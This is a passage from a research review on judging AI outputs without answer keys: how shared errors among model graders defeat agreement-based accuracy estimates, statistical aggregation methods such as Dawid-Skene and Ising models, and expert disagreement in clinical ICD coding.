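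Liu's models also gave free-form answers on AIME, and their wrong answers rarely matched. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer on AIME, but they did on 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions on MMLU-Pro, which has fixed options. Graders that can only accept or reject an answer all make the same error when they misjudge it, so for problems with short answers, an evaluator may learn more by having each model solve the problem and comparing the results than by asking each whether a proposed answer is right.

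### Finding the false claims among the agreed ones

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) had used disagreement between models to flag errors, but models don't disagree when they make the same error. Gorbett and colleagues therefore trained a detector on both models' activations to rank the claims that both probes had accepted. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

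When the detector was trained on labelled claims from the same dataset, it scored 0.82 with mass-mean probes and 0.73 with logistic ones. On datasets it had not seen, it averaged 0.64 and 0.66. For the short facts, reviewing the most suspicious tenth of the agreed claims found 78% of the false ones when the detector was trained on that dataset, and 38% when it was trained on the other four. In some combinations, a transferred detector scored far below 0.5 because it ranked true claims as more suspicious than false ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar weakness in truth probes. They scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, but one trained on a particular kind of lie scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements.

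A version of the detector that read only the better model's activity was slightly more accurate than the one that read both. Logistic probes trained only to tell true claims from false ones ranked the agreed claims better still, at 0.90. Shared errors apparently produce no distinctive pattern in the two models' combined activity, and the best way to find them seems to be to use a more accurate grader.

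Another score needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. It takes the claims both probes accepted and ranks them by the confidence of the less confident probe, lowest first. This ranking scored 0.77 with logistic probes and 0.71 with mass-mean probes, better than the detector did on unfamiliar data. An evaluator could use it to decide which claims a person should check first, but it will miss false claims that both probes accept confidently.

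### Which outputs have an opposite

The contradiction check needs two claims of which exactly one is true. Many factual outputs can supply such pairs once someone splits the text into single statements. For example, "The contract expires in May" can be paired with "The contract does not expire in May", but not with "The contract expires in June", because both dates may be wrong. TruthfulQA has this problem because a question can have many wrong answers. Picking one right and one wrong answer would require the labels that the check is meant to avoid. Forecasts work well if they name an event and a deadline.

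Comparisons between two outputs also produce opposed claims, as long as ties are impossible. An evaluator can show a grader answers A and B, then swap their order. A grader that prefers whichever answer comes first has contradicted itself, and two graders that both do so share an error. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that graders from four open-weight families reversed 55.4% of their preferences when the order changed, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

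Judgments of quality are harder to convert, because "The summary is excellent" and "The summary is poor" can both be false. An evaluator can ask instead whether an essay deserves at least five marks or fewer than five, so exactly one claim should be true. But if the marking rules do not settle the case, as with the Thai bar essay, neither claim is true in the sense the check requires, and a grader's acceptance of both may reflect a real ambiguity. Checking a summary's statements in pairs can also miss a crucial omission, because every statement in the summary may be true.

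The method also requires an opposite for each claim. Gorbett and colleagues built theirs mechanically from the datasets, and only the short facts had true logical negations. The IMDB pairs, "positive" and "negative", are opposites only because the dataset has no mixed reviews. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o write negated questions and then used another model call to reject faulty ones. If a faulty pair remains and both claims are true, two graders that correctly accept both will count as sharing an error, and the minimum is no longer guaranteed.

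Even a well-formed opposite may test a grader's handling of the word "not" more than its knowledge. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When GPT-5.6 Luna had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question 52% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. Judging a negated claim is a different task from answering a negated question, but a grader that overlooks "not" will give a claim and its negation the same verdict.

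Probes have the same difficulty. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that probes trained on "larger than" statements were right about only 7% of "smaller than" statements in one model and 55% in a larger one. Where the wording allows, an evaluator can avoid "not" by writing "at most ten" as the opposite of "more than ten". Reversing the question instead of the claim, so that "No" means "correct", is riskier. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave verdicts no better than chance when the question was reversed this way.

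## Estimating graders' accuracy without answers, or with only a few

Contradictions can show that two graders made at least a certain number of errors between them, but not how often each grader is right. Since the 1970s, statisticians have had a way to estimate each grader's accuracy from votes alone, but it requires the graders to err independently.

### Three graders and three rates of agreement

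Suppose each grader either accepts or rejects an output and is as accurate on good outputs as on bad ones. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and err independently, their rate of agreement is

p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) = (1 + c₁ × c₂) / 2,

where c is twice the accuracy minus one. A grader that guesses has a c of 0, and one that is always right has a c of 1.

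Suppose three graders are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so their values of c are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The first and second agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. An evaluator who knows only these three rates can double each one and subtract 1 to get the products c₁c₂ = 0.48, c₁c₃ = 0.32 and c₂c₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives c₁² = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and the first grader's accuracy is 90%. The same steps recover the other two graders' accuracies.

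Two graders would not be enough, because one rate of agreement can't determine two unknown accuracies. Even with three, c could be −0.8 instead of 0.8, since graders who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time agree with one another exactly as often as graders who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. To rule this out, the evaluator has to assume that most of the graders do better than chance.

Now suppose the second and third graders tend to err on the same items. They are still right 80% and 70% of the time, but both are wrong on 15% of items instead of 6%, which raises their agreement from 62% to 80%. The first grader still errs independently of them.

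| | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if the second and third share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First grader | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Second grader | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| Third grader | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The method now ranks the first grader last, even though it is the best, because it agrees least with the others and the method uses agreement as a sign of accuracy.

The three rates don't reveal the problem, because three unknown accuracies can fit almost any three rates. A fourth grader makes a check possible. If all four err independently, c₁c₂ × c₃c₄, c₁c₃ × c₂c₄ and c₁c₄ × c₂c₃ must be equal. With a fourth grader who is right 75% of the time, the shared errors raise the third product from 0.096 to 0.24 and leave the other two at 0.096. The evaluator would then know that some errors are not independent, but not whether the second and third graders share them or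 the first and fourth do.

### Dawid and Skene's procedure

Few graders are equally accurate on good and bad outputs. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more general method that estimates how often each grader gives each verdict for each true answer. It was originally for assessing doctors whose decisions nobody could check against the truth. With three graders and two possible answers, there are seven unknowns: two rates for each grader and the share of outputs that are good. The votes can fall in eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the unknowns.

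The procedure starts from provisional labels, such as the majority verdicts. It treats these as correct and counts how often each grader errs. It then uses these error rates to weight the votes and calculate a new probability for each item's label. It repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

When a grader's accuracy is p on both kinds of output, its vote multiplies the odds of the answer it chose by p / (1 − p). The three graders in the example multiply the odds by 9, 4 and 2.3 when their errors are independent. If the best grader disagrees with the other two, the result is almost a tie, at 9 against 9.3. When the graders share errors, the estimated accuracies are wrong and give multipliers of about 3, 38 and 4.4, so the second grader decides every verdict and the panel is right 80% of the time. A plain majority would be right 83% of the time, and the first grader alone 90%.

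Dawid and Skene's procedure has given mixed results in tests on model graders. *SkillAggregation* (Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues, 2025) found that it beat a plain majority vote of small models by 0.4 to 0.8 points on three datasets, and a majority vote of larger models by less than half a point. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on panels of 11 to 20 small models. It beat the majority vote by 3 to 11 points on three of six datasets, but on two others it was only 55% accurate, compared with 70% for the majority vote.

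Kohli measured how much reweighting the votes of the nine-model panel described earlier could close the gap between its accuracy and that of a simulated independent panel. Even with access to the correct answers, Dawid and Skene's procedure and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap on any of four datasets. On the dataset with the largest gap, 22 points, that is at most 2.4 points. Matching the independent panel is a demanding target, because reweighting the same votes cannot add information the graders never had. Kohli tested only methods that ignore links between graders, so the result does not show how much a method that models those links could gain.

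### Building dependence into the model

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, adapt a model that physicists use for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Each grader has its own tendency to accept an output, which depends on the true answer. Each pair of graders also has a coupling, which is positive if they tend to accept together. For a given true answer, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

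exp(Σ hⱼJⱼ + Σ WⱼₖJⱼJₖ),

where Jⱼ is 1 if grader j accepts and 0 if it rejects, hⱼ is its tendency to accept, and Wⱼₖ is its coupling with grader k. The second sum runs over all pairs.

If the couplings are the same for good and bad outputs, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights estimated in a way that allows for redundant graders. If the couplings differ, whether two particular graders agree is itself evidence about the output's quality. The paper gives an extreme case in which every grader accepts half the good outputs and half the bad ones, so a single vote is worthless. Most graders vote the same way on a good output, whether to accept or to reject it, but they split about evenly on a bad one. With enough graders, someone who knew this could identify nearly every good output by how lopsided the vote was, while a method that assumes independence would get no information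 from any number of votes.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also construct an example with three graders, two of which tend to vote together while the third tends to vote against them. For one pattern of votes, assuming independence gives 97% confidence in a label that has a 4% chance of being correct. But that pattern occurs on only about one item in 400. Over all the patterns, the rule that assumes independence is right 83.8% of the time and the best possible rule is right 86.2% of the time, so ignoring dependence lowers accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points.

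The gains on real data were larger. Ten language models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was factually correct. The researchers fitted each statistical model of the votes without correct labels, then measured its accuracy.

| | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
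| Weighted vote assuming independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
| Ising model, same couplings for both answers | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ising model, separate couplings for each answer | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

Separate couplings for ten graders require estimating 111 numbers, compared with 66 for shared couplings. That may be why separate couplings brought no benefit on the summaries, where there were only 1,000 items to learn from. The strongest coupling on all three tasks was between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove their results for a rule that uses the true couplings, but they have not shown that their fitting procedure will find those couplings. They suggest using a small labelled set to check how much dependence to include.

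Zhao and colleagues' method, CARE, assumes that scores reflect both the quality of an output and distracting features such as its length. The version for numerical scores writes the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix as S − L. S is mostly zeros and records direct links between pairs of graders. L records a few hidden factors that influence many graders at once. CARE treats the strongest factor as quality and weights each grader by how closely its scores follow that factor.

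On six sets of scored texts, this version had 5% to 33% less error than a plain average. A second version, designed for tasks with two possible verdicts, beat the majority vote by 3 to 21 points on all six tasks tested. The first version did worse than the majority vote on three of those six, so an evaluator who picked the wrong version could lose accuracy without knowing it.

A more basic risk is that quality may not be the strongest influence the graders share. If length affects all their scores more than quality does, CARE will treat length as quality and give the most weight to the graders whose scores depend most on length. Yang and colleagues found that meaningless padding affected stronger graders less than weak ones, but still affected them. When it is unclear whether quality is the strongest shared influence, Zhao and colleagues recommend using a small set of human ratings.

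SkillAggregation, a method from Sun and colleagues, does not model links between graders. A small language model reads each item and estimates the right verdict, and the method learns each grader's skill by trying to reproduce its votes from that estimate. It assumes that graders are independent once both the true answer and the text are fixed. This is more plausible than independence given the answer alone, because the text can explain why some items are hard for every grader.

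With small graders, SkillAggregation beat the majority verdict by 4.9 points at detecting invented claims in dialogues, by 1.3 points on TruthfulQA and by 0.5 points at predicting which chatbot answer people preferred. On the dialogues, training the small model only to copy the majority verdict gained 2.6 points, so giving the method access to the text accounted for much of the improvement. The researchers used 250 labelled examples to choose settings, and they list correlated errors as one of the problems they have not solved.

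### An error common to every grader

Models of dependence between graders can detect errors that some graders share more than others do. An error that affects all graders alike is much harder to detect, because it can produce the same votes as an accurate, independent panel.

Suppose a quarter of good outputs look bad and a quarter of bad outputs look good. Three graders judge only by appearance, which they read correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, independently of one another. If good and bad outputs are equally common, these graders will produce the same pattern of votes as the independent graders in the first example, with pairs agreeing 74%, 66% and 62% of the time. Any method based on votes will therefore estimate their accuracies as 90%, 80% and 70%, when they are actually 70%, 65% and 60%. A fourth grader who judged by appearance would pass the consistency check, and adding a thousand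 more would only improve the panel's accuracy about how the outputs look.

As Gorbett and colleagues note, methods that estimate accuracy from agreement count shared errors as correct answers. In the example above, the evaluator would rank the three graders correctly, because the same misleading appearances affect all of them. But the evaluator would badly overestimate the quality of the labels, and the error would favour any system that is good at making bad outputs look good.

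*JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels made by people and models together, addresses this ambiguity by jointly estimating the probability that the current label is right and the probability that the graders share a lasting bias. It updates both estimates as new judgments arrive, which avoids treating every additional agreement as proof of the label. It cannot remove the ambiguity, because if both explanations for the agreement predict the same votes, the balance between them depends on the method's starting assumptions.

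### What disagreement can rule out

Disagreement between graders supports firmer conclusions than agreement. If two graders give different verdicts on an item with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, whereas graders who give the same verdict may both be right or both be wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this asymmetry to build an alarm that requires no assumption about how errors are correlated.

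Suppose two graders disagree on 40 of 100 items. They have made at least 40 errors between them, so at least one grader has made 20 or more. If the evaluator requires both to be at least 85% accurate, at least one fails, but the disagreement doesn't show which. If the graders agree on all 100 items, their accuracy could still be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Corrada-Emmanuel also describes a method that needs less information, only the number of times each grader chose each label. It goes through every possible composition of the answer key, such as "10 good and 90 bad", and checks whether both graders could meet the standard. If no composition makes this possible, it raises an alarm. An earlier paper, *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024), applied the idea to Claude Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo as they checked another model's arithmetic.

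The main worked example in the 2025 paper uses 25 comparisons between the answers of two chatbots, A and B. A group of people chose A five times, B ten times and a tie ten times, while GPT-4 chose A four times, B eighteen times and a tie three times. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that the two graders cannot both be right more than 46% of the time on every label. This appears to be wrong, because if A had really won six comparisons and B fifteen, with four ties, both graders could have been right on at least two thirds of the items under each label. The logic of the alarm is sound, but these counts do not differ enough to trigger it.

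The same reasoning applies to human experts. People agreed on about 80% of the comparisons in the dataset from which the 25 came. If two experts disagree on 20% of items, they cannot both be more than 90% accurate. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that researchers who build answer keys from expert opinion should report limits of this kind. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) adds in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* that an evaluator can treat a doubtful answer key as one more grader. A conflict then shows that the key or a grader is wrong, but the alarm can't detect a mistake they all share. The alarm also assumes that a correct answer exists. Where there is none, as with the disputed Thai essay, disagreement doesn't prove that anyone is wrong.

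### Scoring graders by what they reveal about one another

Economists have studied the related problem of how to reward people for honest reports that nobody can verify. Their solution, called peer prediction, rewards a report according to how much it reveals about what others will report. Rewarding plain agreement would not work, because everyone could earn the full reward by always saying "accept".

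One version takes the rate at which two graders agree on the same item and subtracts the rate at which their verdicts match on different items. Graders who accept everything agree 100% of the time in both cases, so they score zero. In the first example, where good and bad outputs are equally common, verdicts on different items match half the time. The first and second graders therefore score 74 − 50 = 24 points as a pair, the first and third score 16, and the second and third score 12. Averaging each grader's two pair scores gives 20, 18 and 14, which ranks the graders correctly.

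If the second and third graders share errors and agree 80% of the time, their joint score rises to 30. The averages become 20, 27 and 23, and the best grader comes last again. Graders who all accepted the longer half of the outputs would each score 50, the same as graders who were always right. Peer prediction can expose a grader whose verdicts are careless or always the same, but it rewards any signal graders share, even if that signal isn't quality.

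Balasubramanian and colleagues discuss a method by Ai and colleagues that applies a similar idea to language models. It uses how well one model's answer predicts another's to improve on majority voting. Its guarantees assume that the models are independent given the true answer and that the evaluator already knows accurately how their answers predict one another.

### Fourteen graders that approve too much

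A lenient panel is a practical example of an error shared by all graders, and *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows how a few labels can help. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each comment was valid. People had labelled one model's comments for an earlier study, and Jain and colleagues spent about 200 hours labelling those from five more. Depending on the model, 86.5% to 95.4% of the comments were valid.

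Most of the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. Overall accuracy barely reflects leniency toward invalid comments because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A grader that accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones is right 90.7% of the time, which is less often than a grader that accepts every comment (92.5%).

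Voting cannot fix this, since most graders are wrong about most invalid comments. By Condorcet's theorem, adding independent graders who are each usually wrong makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 14 independent graders each rejected 25% of invalid comments, only 4% of those comments would get the seven rejections needed to defeat them. The actual majority did better, rejecting 19.2%, because the graders tended to notice the same errors. But they also tended to miss the same errors, so more than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 graders, compared with less than 2% if the graders had been independent.

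Jain and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid. Under majority voting, the estimate was wrong by up to 14.8 percentage points. The main cause was missing or wrongly formatted verdicts rather than leniency. These made up about 9.7% of all verdicts, and the voting rule in effect counted them as votes against the comment. After the researchers repaired most of them, the largest error fell to 4.8 points.

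They then tried a "minority veto", which rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 graders do. The largest error in its estimates was 2.8 points after the repairs, and missing verdicts made little difference. They used the human labels to choose the threshold of four, so the method is not label-free. The veto also accepted 69% of invalid comments. Its estimates were close because its mistakes nearly cancelled. At the average error rate, it wrongly rejects about 4.2% of all comments and wrongly accepts about 5.2%. An evaluator could use it to estimate how often a model gives valid feedback, but not to keep invalid feedback from students.

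### Correcting the leniency with labels

For greater precision, Jain and colleagues estimated each grader's leniency and corrected for it. If a share g of a model's comments is valid, and a grader accepts a share t of valid comments and f of invalid ones, it will accept

g × t + (1 − g) × f

of that model's comments. With 14 models grading one another and themselves, there are 196 acceptance rates and only 42 unknowns, which looks like more than enough information.

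Acceptance rates alone don't determine the graders' accuracy or the models' error rates, because different values can produce the same acceptance rates. Suppose a grader accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones, and two models make invalid comments 10% and 5% of the time. The grader will accept 93.9% of the first model's comments and 94.95% of the second's. A stricter grader that accepts 96% of valid comments but only 54% of invalid ones would produce the same two figures if the models made invalid comments 5% and 2.5% of the time. An evaluator can similarly halve the estimated error rate of every model and adjust the graders' estimated accuracy to match, without changing any acceptance rate. Without any labels, the method's largest error was 15.8 points, worse than the majority vote's.

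Calibrating the correction with labels for one model's comments was enough to match the best voting rule. With labels for five models, the error fell to 1.2 points. This is not quite comparable with the best panel's error of 2.8, although Jain and colleagues describe it as twice as good. Calibrating on five models leaves only one for testing, so 1.2 is the average of six separate errors, while 2.8 is the largest of six. The six models were also so similar that guessing each one matched the average of the other five, without consulting any grader, would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The correction beats that guess, but a test on models of more varied quality would be more convincing.

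Such corrections also magnify noise when graders barely distinguish good outputs from bad. To recover g, the evaluator must divide by t − f, which is 0.21 for a grader that accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones. If that grader's measured acceptance rate is off by one percentage point, the estimate of g will be off by almost five.

Labels are most useful when the graders differ from one another. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) simulated panels of 20 graders with a shared bias in what they measured, then used 100 or 400 human labels to learn how their scores related to human judgment. Even graders whose preferences were the opposite of people's caused no difficulty, because the labels were enough to learn that their scores should be reversed. Errors grew only when the graders were near-copies and what they measured was at best partly related to what people valued.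 Such graders' scores contain little information about what people value, and labels cannot add it. In the worst case, with 400 labels, the error was about twice that of a varied panel.

### How many labels a grader can save

If an evaluator can label some of a new model's outputs, the usual approach is to have a grader judge many outputs, measure its average error on the labelled ones and subtract that from the overall result. This removes the grader's bias whatever its cause, including errors that every available grader shares. If the grader's verdicts have a correlation of ρ with the labels, and it can judge as many outputs as necessary, the evaluator needs only 1 − ρ² times as many labels for the same precision as it would without the grader.

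Dorner and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on this saving, which Kohli summarises. If the grader is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of labels by more than half. The saving can be smaller still. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions and the grader's verdicts are also right 80% of the time. The correlation is highest if the grader rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones. Even then, ρ² is only 0.375, and the evaluator still needs 62.5% of the labels. The limit matters most for the newest models, since there may be no better model to grade them. A panel could exceed the limit only by being more accurate than the model under evaluation, and shared errors restrict how much accuracy a panel can gain.

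Jain and colleagues seem to do better than this limit, because their method needs no labels for a new model. It assumes that each grader is equally lenient towards every model, so that labels for old models also serve for new ones. Goel and colleagues found that graders favour models that make the same mistakes as they do, which makes this assumption doubtful. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern that rankings made without labels usually allow for chance in the choice of test items but not for uncertainty about the graders. Labelling a small random sample of the new model's outputs would show whether the old error rates still apply.

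## Clinical coding, where expert coders disagree

Methods that estimate graders' accuracy from their votes assume that each output has one correct verdict. This assumption often fails in clinical coding. A clinical coder reads a patient's note and assigns standard codes to it, which insurers use to set payments and health services use to compile statistics. In the United States, coders choose from about 72,000 billable ICD-10-CM diagnosis codes.

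The codes form a tree. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (Yuan, Strong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of M62 (other disorders of muscle), which branches to M62.83 (muscle spasm) and then M62.830 (muscle spasm of the back). Only codes at the ends of branches are valid for billing. A coder finds a condition in an alphabetical index, checks the exact code in the full list and applies official guidelines. For example, outpatient coders should not code a diagnosis that the doctor only suspects, or a symptom that a confirmed diagnosis explains. A clinic visit may need only two or three codes, but the hospital stays in *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026), a benchmark for following long rulebooks, have almost 13 on average.

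The guidelines leave room for judgment. If a doctor mentions a stable chronic illness in passing, one coder may record it while another records only the reason for the visit. Farkas and Szarvas (2008) note in *Automatic construction of rule-based ICD-9-CM coding systems* that a missed code loses revenue, while an unnecessary one can bring a penalty of three times what it earned and a risk of prosecution for fraud.

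### How far experts differ

French intensive-care doctors code their own patients' diagnoses. Misset, Nakache and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, had two senior doctors from units in other hospitals each recode the same 100 records. Only 18% of the codes were chosen by all three doctors, and 52% were chosen by just one. Kappa was 0.26. The main diagnosis plays a central part in hospital funding. Both outside doctors matched the original main diagnosis in 34% of cases, and neither did in 31%.

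Part of this gap arose because the original doctor had treated the patient and the others had only read the record. But the two outside doctors, who had the same documents and similar training, also disagreed with each other. Their kappa was 0.82 for coma and only 0.42 for acute respiratory failure, the most common diagnosis.

Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, set an easier task. Two rheumatologists coded single lines from the diagnosis lists in outpatient letters, so they did not have to search a long note for conditions worth coding. They used SNOMED CT, a vocabulary with over 100,000 codes for clinical findings. Their codes matched exactly on 73% of the lines they both coded. They matched on 82% of lines where each doctor gave one code, but on only 8% of lines that needed several.

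If each of two codes matched 82% of the time independently, both would match on 67% of lines, so the difficulty of matching two codes explains only part of the drop. Some of the rest comes from how Del-Pinto and colleagues sorted the lines. They counted a line as having a single finding only if both doctors gave it one code, so any line where the doctors disagreed about the number of codes went into the other group. That group was also small, about one line in eight.

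Most of the differences seem to have been between acceptable answers. A panel of clinicians rated 98% of one doctor's code sets and 97% of the other's as good or acceptable. These figures may overstate how good the code sets were, because the two doctors sat on the panel and "acceptable" allowed for missing or overly broad codes. Del-Pinto and colleagues also point out that whether a code is acceptable depends on its purpose. A broad code for arthritis may be good enough for a study of all arthritis patients but useless for finding those with one subtype.

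A code's distance from the right one in the tree of codes is an unreliable substitute for the panel's judgment. One doctor coded "mild colitis" as "disorder of colon", and the panel rejected it, though it was only one step from the right code. Yet about a third of the code sets the panel called acceptable were more than three steps from its own choice.

### Two teams, 110 notes and an audit

To separate mistakes from legitimate differences, someone has to check the codes on which coders disagree. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing sets of codes for the same 110 outpatient notes, which doctors had written from simulated consultations. For the first set, from Yuan and colleagues, two coders worked on each note and an arbiter settled their differences, while the second set used one coder per note. The average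 Jaccard similarity between the two teams' codes was 73%.

These sets contain only about two codes per note, so a single difference greatly lowers their similarity. If every set had two codes, an average similarity of 73% could result from identical sets on 60% of notes and one shared code (a similarity of 1/3) on the other 40%.

Two clinical coders then audited every code, with both teams' sets side by side. They marked each code as defensible or not, and gave a reason for every rejection. They accepted 202 of the first team's 225 codes (89.8%) and 197 of the second team's 228 (86.4%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so arbitration between two coders did not clearly produce better codes than one coder working alone. Removing all 54 rejected codes raised the similarity between the teams only to 77%.

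On one note, the two teams had no codes in common, yet the audit found all four of their codes defensible. The patient had constipation and quadriplegia. One team chose K59.09 (other constipation) and Z28.310 (not vaccinated against COVID-19), and the other chose K59.00 (constipation, unspecified) and G82.50 (quadriplegia, unspecified). An evaluator who used either set as the answer key would give the other team a score of zero.

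The published totals also give a rough estimate of how well agreement between the teams predicted that the auditors would accept a code. If the 110 notes are pooled, a similarity of 73% means that about 190 codes appeared in both teams' sets and about 70 in only one. The audit raised the similarity to just 77%, so it must have removed about 17 of the shared codes and 19 of the others, assuming that the auditors judged a shared code the same way in both sets. They would then have accepted about 91% of the codes that both teams chose and 73% of those that only one team chose.

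Agreement was therefore a useful sign of quality but would have made a poor filter. Keeping only the shared codes would have removed about 19 indefensible codes, but it would also have removed about 50 defensible ones and kept about 17 indefensible ones.

The audit gives more information about superfluous codes than about missing ones. If one team codes a patient's diabetes and the other omits it, the auditors can accept the code without deciding whether the omission was also acceptable. Codes can also be defensible individually but not together, as with the two constipation codes. The 77% therefore doesn't prove that both teams' complete sets of codes were right wherever they differed.

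### Coding style

Shing and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to coding style, by which they mean a coder's or hospital's consistent policy on what to code and how much evidence to require. They describe coding as

p(codes | note, ψ),

the probability of a set of codes given the note and the style ψ. The guidelines determine which codes are admissible, and ψ determines which of these the coder chooses.

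To estimate ψ, the researchers wrote a rubric with ten scales from 1 to 5, six for diagnoses and four for procedures. On the first scale, 1 means coding only the main complaint and 5 means coding every problem in the record. Another scale measures how readily a coder infers a condition from test results or medication. A language model scored a sample of coded notes from each of five sources, and the researchers turned each source's average scores into written instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 then coded other notes from each source, with and without that source's instructions.

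Shing and colleagues scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's codes that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's codes that the model found). The table gives F1 for diagnoses, multiplied by 100.

| | Summarised conversations | Hospital outpatient notes | First team's codes | Second team's codes | Inpatient records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
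| Simple prompt, no style | 44.5 | 28.8 | 47.7 | 45.8 | 48.8 |
| Simple prompt, source's style | 59.1 | 55.2 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 46.1 |
| Simple prompt, every scale at 1 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 50.7 | 54.4 | 10.7 |
| Simple prompt, every scale at 5 | 31.0 | 14.4 | 27.5 | 25.3 | 38.4 |
| Improved prompt, no style | 57.0 | 38.5 | 60.9 | 60.1 | 45.5 |
| Improved prompt, source's style | 59.8 | 56.1 | 65.7 | 64.1 | 46.5 |

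Adding the source's style to the simple prompt raised F1 by 15 to 26 points on the four outpatient sources. Much of this gain did not depend on knowing the particular source. On the hospital outpatient notes, telling the model to code as little as possible gained 22 of the 26 points. An improved prompt without any mention of style gained 10 to 14 points. Adding the source's style to that prompt gained another 18 points on the hospital notes but only 3 to 5 on the other outpatient sources.

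The low scores when every scale is set to 5 show that the model follows the instructions. They are weaker evidence that human coders have consistent styles, because a model told to code everything will differ from most references.

The two teams that coded the same 110 notes are the hardest case for the theory. Their average style scores were nearly identical, differing mainly in how readily they inferred conditions (1.8 against 1.4). If different policies caused their disagreement, the averages would probably differ more. Shing and colleagues conclude that their ten scales miss some aspects of style. The coders may instead have made inconsistent choices from one note to the next, which an evaluator can't write into a grader's instructions as they could a policy.

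The model also scored below the human teams when it was given a style. On any one note, F1 equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity, so it is never lower than J. The two teams' average F1 against each other must therefore have been at least 73, compared with 69.6 and 65.9 for the model using each team's style.

On inpatient records, the source's style lowered F1 from 48.8 to 46.1. Shing and colleagues suspect that their rubric does not fit these records. They developed it on outpatient notes with an average of 2.3 codes, while the inpatient records averaged 14.5 and already scored near the top of several scales. Missing information is another likely cause. The hospital's coders worked from the full record, but the model saw only the discharge summary, and no policy can recover a diagnosis that is missing from that summary. For this reason, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2026),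 in *Symphony for Medical Coding*, combined all the notes from each intensive-care stay, since codes were often missing when they used only one type of note.

A consistent coding policy can still be harmful. Shing and colleagues note that some preferences come close to breaking the rules, such as coding a diagnosis that the doctor recorded only as probable. They also cite work by Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton on Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people. Private Medicare plans, whose payments depend on recorded diagnoses, reported risk scores 6% to 16% higher than those in the traditional programme. Graders that had learned such a policy might agree with one another and approve too many codes.

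### When a coder helps to set the answer key

Evaluators still often score coding systems against one set of codes. *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026), for instance, treats the professional coders' set as the ground truth. Using the majority choice of several coders instead should remove some individual habits and mistakes, but it creates a problem when the same coders are measured against it.

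The organisers of a 2007 challenge on coding radiology reports used the majority vote of three annotators as the reference. Farkas and Szarvas published the F1 scores between the annotators and those of a simple program built mainly from the official coding guide. These are the figures for the training reports.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | – | 74 | 66 | 84 |
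| Annotator 2 | 74 | – | 71 | 88 |
| Annotator 3 | 66 | 71 | – | 82 |
| Program | 75 | 79 | 75 | 86 |

The annotators scored 66 to 74 against one another but 82 to 88 against the majority, partly because each annotator's own answers counted toward that majority. If three people answer yes/no questions by tossing coins, any two agree half the time, but each agrees with the majority 75% of the time, because a person differs from the majority only when both of the others give the opposite answer.

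Counting competent graders' own votes toward the majority similarly raises their agreement with it. If three independent graders are each right 80% of the time, any two of them agree on 68% of items, and each agrees with the majority of the three on 84%. A fourth grader of the same quality, who has no vote, agrees with that majority on only 74%. The 10-point gap is entirely due to the three graders having votes. The rise from 68% to 74% reflects the majority's greater accuracy.

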